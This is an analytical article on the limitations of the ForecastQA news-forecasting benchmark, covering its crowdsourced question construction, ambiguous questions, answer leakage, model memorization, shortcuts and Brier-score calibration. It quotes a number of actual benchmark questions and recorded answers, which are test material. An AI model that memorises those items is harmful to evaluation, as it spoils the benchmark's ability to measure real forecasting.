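# Limitations and criticisms of the ForecastQA benchmark

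## How ForecastQA was built and what its authors reported

ForecastQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers, that measures how well language models predict events in the news. It has 10,392 questions about events of 2019, each either yes-or-no or multiple choice with four options. The INK Lab at the University of Southern California released a first version in 2020, and Jin, Khanna and colleagues presented the finished work in *ForecastQA* (2021) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

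Most earlier work on automated forecasting used structured data, such as time series of monthly inflation figures or event-based knowledge graphs, which record who did what to whom and when. Human forecasters often have neither and instead make judgments from the news and what they already know, especially where past data is scarce. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), who introduced the later benchmark Autocast in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, point out that such forecasting relies on scarce expertise, so people apply it to only a few questions. A model that could do it from ordinary news text would therefore be useful.

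One ForecastQA question, an example of the kind of problem Jin and colleagues had in mind, is whether primary schools in Europe will admit non-vaccinated children around September 2019. No time series can answer this, and any clues would be in articles about laws and school policy.

### Testing a forecaster on the past

The most trustworthy way to test a forecaster is a live test, which means asking it questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows and waiting to see what happens. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard but note that it can take months or years, which is too slow for researchers who want to compare this month's model with last month's.

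ForecastQA is a retrospective test. The tester picks a past moment T, asks about events between T and the present, and withholds information that became available only after T. Paleka and colleagues call this method backtesting, and Zou and colleagues call it retrodiction. The answers are already known, so scoring is immediate. If the withholding works, models can also practise on past events, which gives them an advantage over people. As Zou and colleagues observe, a person cannot practise by estimating how likely the collapse of the Soviet Union looked in 1980, because they already know it happened.

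Withholding an event's outcome from a model requires that both the model's training text and any news supplied during the test predate the event. ForecastQA's rules cover only the supplied news. This mattered little for the models that Jin and colleagues tested, because they were built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, before any of the events in question. It matters a good deal when newer models are tested on the same questions, because their training text may include reports of those events.

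### The task

On its project page, the USC INK Lab defines the input as a question *q*, a timestamp *t*, a set of choices *C* and a corpus *A* of news articles. The output is one choice from *C*. A model may read an article *a* only if its publication date *d(a)* comes before the timestamp, so the permitted reading is

*A*ₜ = { *a* in *A* : *d(a)* < *t* }.

The score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the recorded answer.

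The date *t* is the question timestamp, which limits the news the model may read. For the vaccination question, whose choices are yes and no, the timestamp is 1 September 2019, so the model may search news from the start of 2015 through 31 August 2019. The timestamp is separate from the words "around September 2019" in the question, which give the period the question covers.

In ordinary question answering, the model has to find an answer that is already in the text, but if ForecastQA's date limit works, no permitted article contains the answer. According to the INK Lab, a system must therefore search for articles relevant to an event that none of them reports, work out how the events in those articles are related in time and cause, and then make "an educated guess".

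Each ForecastQA question comes with ten articles retrieved from a corpus of half a million. Even ten were too long for the models of the time to process together, so Jin and colleagues summarized them first. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) still uses ForecastQA's yes-no questions and follows the same approach. An off-the-shelf summarizer picks two sentences from each article, and the model sees no other news. For the vaccination question, that is twenty sentences out of more than four and a half years of coverage. When an answer is wrong, accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the model judged the future poorly or never received the one useful sentence.

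Jin and colleagues also ran closed-book tests, in which the model is given only the question and the answer choices, without the articles. These tests are a useful control because any score above chance must come from the model's training or from the wording of the question and choices.

### From news article to question

Jin and colleagues began with 509,776 articles published between 2015 and 2019, which came from LexisNexis, a commercial news archive. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the questions. Each worker saw a randomly chosen article from 2019, called the gold article, and used it to write a question whose answer it contains.

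Question writers had to ask something that people could have guessed, but not known, before the article appeared. A question whose answer was already public would test memory or search, and one that nobody had any basis for guessing, such as what a passer-by would tell a reporter, would test luck. The vaccination question meets both requirements reasonably well, because someone who followed European health policy through the summer of 2019 could have formed a view in August about what schools would do, without being sure of it.

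The worker also marked the evidence sentence, which is the sentence in the gold article that establishes the answer. For the vaccination question, this would be the sentence that reports what the schools did or would do. Marking it lets other people check the recorded answer against the text.

Unlike yes-no questions, four-choice questions need three wrong answers, known as distractors. If all three are implausible, a reader who knows nothing about the news can find the right answer by elimination, and the question no longer tests forecasting.

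Every question also had to contain a time phrase, such as "in July 2019" or "by September 2019". Without one, a question about whether schools will admit non-vaccinated children has no date on which to judge the answer. The time phrase also makes a statement from a news report at least look like a forecast.

All of ForecastQA's questions are back-generated, meaning that Mechanical Turk workers wrote them after the event, from an article reporting the outcome, and worded them as if asking beforehand. Much of the later criticism depends on this order, since in a forecasting tournament people write the questions before the event. The random selection of articles adds another difficulty, because workers had to write a question even if the article reported nothing that anyone would have wanted to forecast.

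Three workers then checked each question together with its answer and timestamp. This check removed 31% of the questions. The final dataset has 10,392 questions, so workers wrote about 15,000 if this was the only cut.

### Which date is the timestamp?

Jin and colleagues describe the timestamp in two ways that are not quite consistent. In the main text, it is the first day of the month in which the gold article appeared. The vaccination question fits this description, since its timestamp of 1 September 2019 points to a gold article from that month. According to the appendix, however, the workers who checked a question could adjust its timestamp, and the dataset has 218 distinct dates.

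The gold articles all come from 2019, so the rule in the main text could produce at most twelve dates. The great majority of the 218 must have come from something else, presumably the checkers' adjustments. The INK Lab's project page gives yet another definition of the timestamp, as the last possible date on which the question "remains a forecasting question". That describes what a checker would look for rather than a calendar rule, and it fits the appendix better.

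The choice of timestamp affects both how hard a question is and how likely its answer is to leak. If a gold article appeared on 20 September, a timestamp of 1 September excludes nearly three weeks of earlier news, which makes the question harder but leaves a wide gap between the articles the model can use and the outcome. A timestamp of 19 September adds eighteen days of reporting, which makes the forecast easier but increases the chance that another newspaper had already printed the answer. A reader who knows only the rule in the main text would assume that every question has the wide gap.

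### Size and headline result

The final dataset has 8,210 questions for training models, 1,090 for tuning them and 1,092 for testing them, which is large for the field. Zou and colleagues gathered every question they could from three public forecasting tournaments and got 6,707, about half of which had not yet resolved. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built the benchmark in *Introducing FORECAST* from questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and kept 2,256 after filtering for clear outcomes and enough human forecasts. Tournament questions are limited to what forecasters choose to ask, whereas crowdworkers can keep writing questions as long as they are paid, which makes crowdsourcing attractive to anyone who needs thousands of questions to train a model.

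The best model in the final paper, a BERT-based system, answered 60.1% of the test questions correctly. Humans, who answered after the events had happened, scored 79.4%. The abstract in the conference's publication record lists 61.0% for the model, a difference of about ten questions. Both versions report a gap of about 19 points between humans and the model, which fits 60.1% better.

Guessing at random would score 50% on the yes-no questions and 25% on the four-choice ones, so the model was well above chance overall. It is harder to tell how much of that margin comes from forecasting, because the overall score combines two question types with different chance levels and depends on the article search and summarizing as well as the final judgment.

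Jin and colleagues drew a fairly modest conclusion from these results, presenting the gap between model and human as room for improvement and hoping that the dataset would help others close it. Their larger claim was that a model has to make a forecasting judgment because the task limits what it can read. This holds only if the model cannot learn the outcome some other way and the question was sensible to ask beforehand. Three people checked each question the crowdworkers wrote, and nearly a third were thrown out. By reporting this, Jin and colleagues conceded that people without training in forecasting often fail to write a usable question. It remained unclear how many bad questions had passed the check.

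Later researchers raised these objections, not all of them against ForecastQA itself:

- Zou and colleagues judged a high percentage of the questions to be nonsensical or ambiguous, and put this down to crowdworkers who had no experience of forecasting.
- They also called the human comparison unrealistic, because people had answered in retrospect.
- Yuan and colleagues objected that ForecastQA "lacks confidence assessment": a model picks an answer and gets no credit for knowing how sure to be.
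- Paleka and colleagues found that back-generated questions in two other datasets often contain shortcuts, patterns in the wording that predict the answer without any reasoning about the future. Their evidence does not come from ForecastQA, and it bears on the benchmark only by inference, because the Mechanical Turk workers also wrote their questions from news reports of the outcome.

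## Unclear and badly formed questions

The main published objection to ForecastQA's wording is a short passage in the related-work section of the Autocast paper. Zou and colleagues write that the questions, which came from inexperienced crowdworkers, are "often nonsensical or ambiguous given the lack of additional context", and they quote two examples. They say Autocast's own questions came from experienced forecasters and are "always unambiguous given the full question description".

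Nonsensical questions add noise to the scores because every model has to guess. Ambiguous questions are harder to spot. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* defines an ambiguous question as one specified too loosely for it to be clear how it should resolve, that is, which answer should count as correct when the forecast period ends. A model can interpret such a question reasonably, forecast the event correctly and still be marked wrong, because the recorded answer follows the question writer's interpretation.

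### The two examples

Zou and colleagues quote a question about how many people "the Representative of an internet" will speak to by September 2019. A noun seems to be missing after "internet". The person could be a spokesperson for an internet company or, judging by the capital R, a member of the US House of Representatives. A forecaster who identified the speaker would still need to know the occasion, because a town hall talk and a televised speech reach very different numbers of people. It is also unclear whether to count one audience or several, and whose count would settle the answer. The answer choices were presumably four numbers, which would suggest the size of the audience but give a forecaster no reason to prefer one of them.

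The other example, "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?", is grammatical, but whether there were volunteers in 2016 was already settled by 2019. The only uncertainty was whether a journalist would mention it.

To answer the question, a forecaster would need to know which volunteers and, more importantly, which article it means. If any article counts, the answer is almost certainly yes, since some local paper will have reported that a club or charity found nobody to help that year. If only the gold article counts, nobody could make a forecast without knowing which article the Mechanical Turk worker was reading. A recorded answer of "no" would be worse, because one article cannot establish that no other article made the statement.

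Naming the organisation would make this question clearer, but there would still be little point in asking it. Rethink Priorities treats this as a separate fault and calls such questions uncompelling, meaning not interesting or important enough for forecasters to think about.

### Why the context is missing

Workers wrote their questions with the gold article open. In an article, "the representative" or "the volunteers" is usually clear because an earlier sentence gives the name. Someone answering the question has only the question, the choices and perhaps some retrieved articles, which may be about other people. Questions can also leave out events and thresholds that the article makes clear. A worker who has just read that a company's sales rose by 12% might ask whether sales will rise "significantly" without noticing that the word has no fixed meaning for other readers.

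Question writers can easily make this mistake and miss it, because they have the article in mind. Checking was only a partial safeguard. The USC INK Lab describes the questions as "collected and verified via crowdsourcing efforts", so the checkers were crowdworkers too. Any checker who compared the recorded answer with the gold article had the same context as the writer, and was just as likely to overlook what was missing from the question.

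Workers sometimes added the compulsory time phrase to sentences where it didn't fit. One ForecastQA question reads "When will summer end by September 2019?" Here "when" asks for a date, but "by September 2019" sets a deadline that partly gives away the answer. Astronomers would put the end of the northern summer on 23 September that year and meteorologists on 31 August, while in Australia summer had been over for months. All of these dates were known in advance, so there is nothing to forecast. The worker may have meant something more specific, such as the end of a summer sale or school holiday described in the gold article.

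Even in a reasonable question, "by September 2019" can mean before the month begins or before it ends. On the first reading, a question with a timestamp of 1 September covers a period that is already over when the model makes its forecast.

### What resolution criteria add

Forecasting tournaments deal with these problems by giving each question resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as each answer. Autocast takes its questions from three tournaments: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. The questions are true-or-false, multiple choice, or ask for a number or a date. Each one has a start date, when people begin forecasting, a close date, when they stop, and a background description that includes the precise resolution criteria.

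Without its description, a tournament question can be as vague as one from ForecastQA. In summary form, one Autocast question is about when the US-Canada border will reopen, and the recorded answer is 8 November 2021. The United States began admitting vaccinated Canadian visitors by land again that day, but Canada had been admitting vaccinated Americans since 9 August. Either date is a fair answer to the short question, so a forecaster needs the description to know which one counts.

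Some questions are clear without resolution criteria. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, FutureSearch's guide for users of an automated forecasting tool, gives the example of asking when the AI company Anthropic will first sell shares to the public. The guide recommends adding criteria once a question involves a threshold, a source of truth or a deadline. By that standard, nearly all ForecastQA questions need them, since every question has a time phrase.

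The question of whether primary schools in Europe will admit non-vaccinated children around September 2019 is unclear because "Europe" covers dozens of countries with different laws. Schools in England admitted children whatever their vaccination status. Italy had compulsory vaccinations and could keep unvaccinated children out of nursery school, but from the age of six it could only fine their parents. "Yes" is therefore a defensible answer for both countries, but a worker who had just read about Italy's nursery ban might still have recorded "no".

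A tournament version might look like this:

> On 30 September 2019, will Italian law allow state primary schools to enrol a child who has not had all the compulsory vaccinations? Forecasts close at midnight, Rome time, on 31 August 2019. The answer is no if a law or decree in force on 30 September requires schools to turn away such a child aged six or over, and yes otherwise. The text in the *Gazzetta Ufficiale*, the Italian government's official journal, determines the answer. Fining parents or sending a child home during an outbreak does not count as refusal. A child with a medical exemption counts as vaccinated.

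This version is about ten times as long as the original, and most of the extra words cover disputable cases. The question now specifies one country and an exact day, and asks what the law allows rather than what thousands of schools do. It also specifies the document that would prove the answer, as FutureSearch advises.

The rewritten question is also too easy, which the vague wording hid. Italian law already allowed these children into primary school, and a change within a month was very unlikely, so an informed forecaster would have given "yes" a probability close to 100%. A tournament editor would probably have replaced it with a less certain question, such as whether the German parliament would pass the measles vaccination bill that the cabinet had approved in July.

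Back-generated questions can also have criteria. The procedure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) generates such questions from news articles and adds a body text to each title to remove ambiguity. A later step checks each question against a set of guidelines and rephrases it. The added text must be written carefully, because context written with hindsight can reveal the outcome. Still, ForecastQA's questions lacked context because of the chosen format as well as the workers' inexperience.

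### How common are the bad questions?

Zou and colleagues write that "a high percentage" of ForecastQA's questions have such faults, but they do not report a count, how many questions they read, how they picked them or what they counted as a fault. Their two examples show that some very bad questions passed the check. But two questions out of 10,392, chosen by researchers presenting a rival dataset, do not indicate how common such questions are.

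In *Navigating Tomorrow*, Nako and Jatowt (2025) attribute "ambiguity and the lack of context" in ForecastQA to crowdsourcing and present Autocast as an attempt to overcome these problems. They give no examples or count of their own, and appear to be restating what Zou and colleagues wrote. Their own dataset does not solve the problem, because its questions have no resolution criteria. GPT-3.5 reduced each news event to one sentence, which Nako and Jatowt put into a template asking whether the event would happen in a given month.

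The way ForecastQA was built gives a better clue to how many bad questions remain. Checkers rejected 31% of the questions. If all of those were bad, and the checkers caught nine in ten bad questions, about 5% of the final dataset would still be bad. The share would be 15% if they caught three in four, and 45% if they caught only half. Nobody has measured how many they caught, so what Jin and colleagues reported is compatible with either a small problem or a large one.

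Jin and colleagues also ran an answerability study, which could be mistaken for a reply to the charge. They tested BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, with different amounts of help:

| What the model could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 54.7% |
| The question and the gold article | 76.9% |
| The question and the evidence sentence | 84.4% |

The 22-point gain from the gold article is good evidence that workers took their answers from the text rather than inventing them. The questions could still be unclear, because the gold article supplies the context that Zou and colleagues found missing. A model could answer the "Representative of an internet" question by matching words if it were given a sentence that names the speaker and the size of the audience.

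Even with the evidence sentence, BERT-base got about one question in six wrong. Some of those questions may be badly formed or have the wrong recorded answer, and the model probably got others wrong through its own mistakes. The study cannot distinguish these cases. To test clarity directly, two people could each read the questions without the article, write down what would have to happen for each answer to be correct, and compare what they wrote.

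### Are tournament questions always clear?

The claim that Autocast's questions are "always unambiguous" is too strong. Later in the same paper, Zou and colleagues write only that the questions "tend to have" clear resolution criteria. Experienced forecasters also did not write all of the wording. To balance the answers to the true-or-false questions, Zou and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce a negated copy of each one and checked the negations by hand. These copies make up nearly a third of the enlarged dataset. The background descriptions belong to the original questions, so a reader of a negated copy may have to reverse the resolution terms.

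Forecasting platforms also annul some tournament questions, which means they cancel them without giving an answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, so even experienced writers with written criteria sometimes produce questions that nobody can fairly settle. They add that even professionally curated questions often lead to disputes over how they should resolve. The 8% is not an error rate for Autocast, because its test set includes only resolved questions and should mostly exclude annulled ones.

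Questions can also fail because the data needed to resolve them is unavailable. Bosse and colleagues built a system in which language models write forecasting questions, and had an expert forecaster resolve 100 of them by hand. Three had to be annulled, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the sources named in the criteria did not publish the figures. Ambiguity is also hard to remove. The system kept only questions that an automated ambiguity check had given the highest of four grades, but outside forecasters still rejected 12 of a sample of 149 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

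A clearly worded question can still be a bad forecasting question. A participant in a competition based on Autocast complained that many questions became a "historical fact lookup" a day or two before they closed, because by then the event had either happened or had little time left to happen. Autocast's organisers replied on the competition's forum (*Forecasting*, 2022). They agreed that this makes some questions easier, but argued that many stay uncertain until the end.

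Tournament questions are probably clearer than ForecastQA's on average, because they have written criteria and competitors have a reason to point out loopholes. But nobody seems to have graded both sets by the same standard, so the size of the difference is unknown. Nobody appears to have audited ForecastQA's questions, and Jin and colleagues do not appear to have answered the objection in print.

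Bosse and colleagues found that resolving a question by hand, with AI assistance and careful checking, took 13 minutes on average. At that pace, one person could check 100 randomly chosen ForecastQA questions for clarity in about 22 hours. If 30 of them were unclear, the share in the whole dataset would probably be between 22% and 40%.

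## How answers can leak into the test

Even a clearly worded question tests forecasting poorly if the forecaster can learn the outcome without predicting it. ForecastQA limits only the supplied news by date, so information about the outcome can still leak to the model through the question's wording, facts that were public before the timestamp, or the model's training data.

### Questions nobody could have asked

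One ForecastQA question asks which country's weapons will feature in "the attack on Saudi oil sites" by September 2019. Drones and missiles struck two Saudi oil plants on 14 September that year, and a Mechanical Turk worker wrote the question from a report of the attack. In August, only the attackers could have known to ask it. The wording reveals that an attack will happen, which is the hardest part to predict. The answer, Iran, is then fairly easy to guess, because Iran was already arming the Houthi forces in Yemen, who had been sending drones into Saudi Arabia for months.

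Another question asks what kind of $60 billion package Angela Merkel's government will agree to support in September 2019. A reader learns from the question that the German coalition will reach an agreement, in which month, and at what cost. The choices are climate policies, infrastructure, immigration policies and health care, and Germans had spent the summer arguing about climate. Despite these clues, the best model chose health care. Jin and colleagues traced the mistake to an article the model had retrieved about Merkel's own health.

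These questions still test conditional prediction. "If someone attacks Saudi oil sites, whose weapons will they use?" is a reasonable question that an analyst might well ask, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have predicted the attack.

The choice of events also leaks information about the answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. For example, Paleka and colleagues note that schools closing in Nevada is news, while schools staying open in Washington is not. Their evidence comes mainly from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions written by language models from each day's news, which Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?*. One of its questions, to which the answer is yes, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024.

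A good forecaster would have put the probability of this close to zero, but someone who knew how the questions were written would have said "yes", because a question writer is unlikely to invent a street and block number. Dai and colleagues also told their model to write one true-or-false question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" for each article, so the probability of "yes" starts at about 50% however unlikely the event. Someone who knows this will do better on such questions than a forecaster who doesn't.

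Dai and colleagues acknowledge that news-based questions leave out events that never occurred. They had a language model score every question on seven principles, including whether it was free of leaks and whether its answer was too obvious. They kept only questions that scored at least 13 out of 14, and the Detroit question was among them.

### What a model can score without the news

To test how well a model could score using shortcuts alone, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on questions from several sources. They used a 2021 version, which was too old to have been trained on text about the events, and gave it no articles. All the training questions predated the test questions, and the yes-no sets had equal numbers of each answer, so always answering "yes" would score 50%.

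DeBERTa scored about 80% on Daily Oracle, far above chance. The paper is inconsistent about which questions this refers to, giving over 80% on yes-no questions in one place and up to 80% on four-choice questions in another. When Paleka and colleagues recreated the dataset with newer models and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-choice questions right. But it did only slightly better than chance on questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, so it probably wasn't especially good at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues believe it had learned easy shortcuts.

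They did not test ForecastQA, but it probably has similar shortcuts. People, not language models, wrote its questions, so the clues may be different. Jin and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with their closed-book tests, in which the strongest model was BERT-large.

| Questions | Model | Chance | Accuracy without articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, recreated, four-choice | DeBERTa | 25% | 55% |
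| ForecastQA, four-choice | BERT-large | 25% | 45.4% |
| ForecastQA, yes-no | BERT-large | 50% | 67.3% |
| Manifold, yes-no | DeBERTa | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus, yes-no | DeBERTa | 50% | 55% |

The models and test conditions differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. But BERT-large did noticeably better on ForecastQA's yes-no questions than DeBERTa did on the platforms' questions, which people wrote before the events.

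Access to news articles added very little to accuracy on ForecastQA. The best model, which could read articles, scored 70.3% on yes-no questions and 48.4% on four-choice ones. Its score on the whole test set was 60.1%, compared with 57.6% for BERT-large without articles, a difference of about 27 questions out of 1,092. Random guessing would score about 38% on this mix of questions, so BERT-large achieved nearly nine-tenths of the best model's improvement over chance.

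Jin and colleagues suggest that their models failed to pick out what mattered in the articles. Their analysis of 50 of the best model's mistakes supports this, attributing 28% to irrelevant articles and 24% to poor use of relevant ones. But weak reading only explains why the articles helped so little, not how a model with no articles got two-thirds of the yes-no questions right.

Some of that success could come from general knowledge. One question asks who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019, with South Korea, South Africa, Syria and Portugal as the options. Anyone who knows that South Korea is Japan's neighbour and has long quarrelled with it can guess the answer without reading the news. Human forecasters routinely use such background knowledge, and it is fine for a model to do the same.

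Shortcuts are the other likely source. In four-choice questions, workers took the right answer from the article but made up the distractors, so the right answer may be longer or oddly specific. One recorded answer is that Liverpool will become the first English team to play 400 international games, and it would be hard to invent three equally detailed alternatives. In yes-no questions, the clue would have to be in the question's wording. Without articles, BERT-base got 69.5% of the "yes" questions and 62.9% of the "no" questions right, so it was not giving the same answer every time.

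Jin and colleagues also estimated that closed-book BERT-base would reach 70% with 100,000 training questions, ten points above their best model with articles. BERT acquired its general knowledge before training on ForecastQA, so steady improvement from more questions suggests that it was learning how the workers wrote. But it could also have been learning to apply that knowledge, and the projection goes far beyond the 8,210 training questions that exist.

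Two simple tests would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model on the four answer choices without the question. Any score well above 25% would have to come from the choices. For yes-no questions, they could replace the names of people, companies and countries with neutral labels. If accuracy held up, the model must have been relying on the wording, and if it fell to chance, the model must have needed to know who was involved. Jin and colleagues do not report either test. Their results probably reflect a mixture of shortcuts and general knowledge, in unknown proportions.

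### Answers that were already public

Some ForecastQA questions had answers that were already known on the day of their timestamp. One is "How old will Coco Gauff be in July 2019?", although the tennis player had turned 15 that March. Another asks which artist will have a single called "You Need to Calm Down" in August 2019, although Taylor Swift had released it in June. A third asks who will host the 2020 Olympics, which the International Olympic Committee had awarded to Tokyo in 2013.

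The best model's answer to the Olympics question was Hong Kong. Jin and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of common sense, because the question requires knowing that Tokyo is in Japan. They may be right, but the error is a failure to recall or look up a fact, and counting it as a forecasting error makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret.

The same problem affects one of ForecastQA's worked examples. The question asks which wild animal people will find on the Outer Banks of North Carolina in September 2019, and the answer is horses. In the worked solution, a model reads about a bill to protect the horses, infers that people will protect them, and concludes that they will still be there in September. But horses have lived on the Outer Banks for centuries, so a travel guide would be enough to answer the question. Turtles, one of the answers marked wrong, also live there.

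A question about an uncertain event can also reduce to arithmetic. One asks how long Xiyue Wang, an American student held in Iran, will remain in prison from August 2019. Jin and colleagues list it under addition and subtraction, with a sentence saying that he received a ten-year term in August 2016, which leaves seven years. Iran freed him in a prisoner exchange in December 2019. If the recorded answer is seven years, a forecaster who predicted the exchange would have been marked wrong.

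ForecastQA had a check that should have removed questions with known answers. Workers had to say whether a few people in the past, excluding anyone mentioned in the article, could have answered with complete certainty. Three checkers then considered the same point, and the majority decided. The checkers had to judge what other people knew, so one who doesn't follow tennis might easily assume that Gauff's age was uncertain. Two such votes were enough to keep a question.

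Searching the earlier news for each answer would have been more reliable. ForecastQA already had a corpus going back to 2015, and a June article naming Swift's new single would have shown that the answer to that question was already public. Nobody seems to have counted how many answers such a search would find.

### What models have already read

Models can also learn outcomes from ForecastQA's own training questions, which come with answers and cover events from across 2019. Suppose a model is trained on the question about Merkel's $60 billion package and then tested on a June question about whether her coalition will agree on climate measures. Its training data already contained the answer, even though every article it can use for the test question is from before June.

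Splitting the questions by date, with the earliest for training and the latest for testing, would prevent this. Jin and colleagues do not report whether they did so, but comparing the timestamps in the three files would show it. If they split the questions at random, some of the closed-book success could come from this overlap.

The researchers were more careful about the text from which models first learn language. They left RoBERTa and ALBERT, two successors to BERT, out of the main results because some of their training text dated from after 1 January 2019, the earliest timestamp. In an appendix, RoBERTa-large scored 61.3%, compared with 59.1% for BERT-large with the same design. This is weak evidence of leakage, because RoBERTa beats BERT on many other tests and ALBERT did worse than BERT. RoBERTa's main collection of news also ended in February 2019, so it could have covered only a small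 part of the year.

Any current model was trained on far more text about 2019. Results from Daily Oracle, whose questions cover events from 2020 to 2024, give an idea of how much this might matter. When Dai and colleagues asked the questions without supplying articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April 2024, got 77.7% of the four-choice questions about 2021 right but only 61.8% of those about 2024. GPT-4's score fell from 70.6% to 51.6% over the same years. Memorization probably accounts for much of this, but not all of it, because most models also did worse on newer questions when they were given the article the question was generated from.

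ForecastQA's events are older still, and its questions and answers have been online since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on the benchmark itself. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in financial prediction, warns that models can draw on memorised facts about the future even when they are given no later documents. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) describe how this problem changes over time, as events that were still in the future for last year's models are in this year's training data. Testing this year's models on those events measures recall.

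Telling a model to answer as though it were August 2019 does not remove its memory of later events, and the answer does not show whether the model used that memory. A model may also be unable to report its own cutoff date reliably. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models for their cutoff dates and got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Rather than rely on those answers, they tested the models only on events after the models' release in April 2025.

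That option is not available for ForecastQA, because its events will always be from 2019. The benchmark can still fairly test BERT, or a new model trained only on text from before 2019. *The New Quant* recommends this kind of date filtering for training data. For an ordinary current model, a high score on ForecastQA would be very hard to interpret.

### Filtering out the leaks

Researchers keep writing questions from past news because it is an easy way to get enough of them to train a model. Tournament questions are also mostly yes-no, so a model that reasons badly still gets half of them right and learns from its lucky guesses. Chandak and colleagues give these reasons for their approach in OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 training questions that language models wrote from about 248,000 news articles. The questions are open-ended, usually with a name or place as the answer, so a model can't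 get half of them right by guessing or find clues in badly chosen answer options.

One model wrote up to three questions for each article, and a second rejected any that the article did not clearly answer or that were not forward-looking. The second model then picked the best question from each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions, over 60,000, contained the exact answer in the title, background or resolution criteria, despite explicit instructions to the first model to avoid this. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of them, and a simple text search removed the rest. The figure shows how often added context can reveal the outcome, though it doesn't apply directly to ForecastQA, whose questions have no background section.

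Chandak and colleagues then tested the filtering by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better, and training on just 10,000 questions that had been through every filter improved it further. The unfiltered questions probably taught the model to look for the answer in the question, which is useless when the answer isn't there.

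The filters catch an answer that appears in the text, but they can miss an event that the question assumes will happen. Chandak and colleagues' sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. As a precaution, they let the model read news only up to a month before the outcome. They take the news from fixed monthly archives because date-limited web searches let later information through, as *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) confirms. But in mid-June, Denys Shmyhal was still prime minister and parliament had not scheduled a vote to replace him. The question reveals that he will be replaced within a month, much as the ForecastQA question reveals the attack on Saudi oil sites.

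Chandak and colleagues did extra checks on their test questions. They started with 1,000 and used a model with web search to remove any it could not answer and to find the earliest date on which each outcome was known. Finding that date addresses the problem with Swift's single, since newspapers often mention events weeks or months after they happen. The researchers then reviewed the remaining questions by hand and kept 302. ForecastQA's test questions came from the same crowdsourcing process as its training questions, and Jin and colleagues do not describe any extra checks for them.

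## Scores, probabilities and the human comparison

Yuan and colleagues objected that ForecastQA does not assess confidence. If one forecaster gives a 55% chance of rain on Saturday and another gives 99%, both would answer "yes" to a yes-no question and get the same accuracy score, although anyone planning an outdoor wedding would treat the two forecasts very differently.

Their criticism, which cites the 2020 version of ForecastQA, goes too far. In the finished paper, Jin and colleagues list a Brier score next to each model's accuracy, but they don't report probabilities from the human participants or analyze calibration. A reader therefore can't tell whether the answers to which a model gave 70% were right about 70% of the time.

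### Worse than no opinion

The Brier score is the squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. Jin and colleagues calculate it as

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

where *N* is the number of questions and the sum covers every answer choice of every question. For each choice, *p* is the probability the model gives it, and *y* is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0. The worst is 2, for a model that puts 100% on a wrong answer every time.

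A model that guesses uniformly on a yes/no question gives each answer 50% and scores (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.50, whatever the outcome. On a four-choice question, it gives each choice 25% and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

| | Yes-no accuracy | Yes-no Brier score | Four-choice Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Most accurate model, with articles | 70.3% | 0.537 | 0.650 |
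| BERT-large, closed-book | 67.3% | 0.447 | 0.653 |
| Random baseline | 48.6% | 0.684 | 0.827 |

On yes-no questions, the most accurate model's probabilities scored worse (higher) than the 0.50 it would have got by giving 50% to every answer. It picked the right answer 70% of the time, so the problem must have been overconfidence. Excessive caution could not have pushed the score above 0.50. A model that was right as often but always 95% sure would score about 0.54. If the model had made the same choices with 70% confidence in each, it would have scored 0.42.

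BERT-large without articles did much better, scoring 0.447. It would have scored about 0.44 by giving its preferred answer a 67% probability every time. It also had the best Brier score on the whole test set, 0.543 against 0.589 for the most accurate model. Another version of BERT-large that read articles scored 0.545, so these results don't show that reading the news makes a model overconfident.

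The problem is easy to miss because a score of 0.537 looks respectable next to the random baseline's 0.684. A forecaster who draws a probability at random between 0 and 100% will average about 0.67, because many of those draws are confidently wrong. The baseline apparently did something similar, so it is much easier to beat than a constant answer of 50%. Jin and colleagues also write that "a confident model gets low Brier scores", which holds only if the model is nearly always right.

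### What accuracy leaves out

Under the Brier score, a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. If they think an event has probability *q* and report *p*, the score they should expect on a yes-no question is

2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The first penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should expect a score of 0.42 if they report 70%, but 0.60 if they report 100%. Their expected accuracy is 70% either way, so a researcher who selects models by accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that reports 70%.

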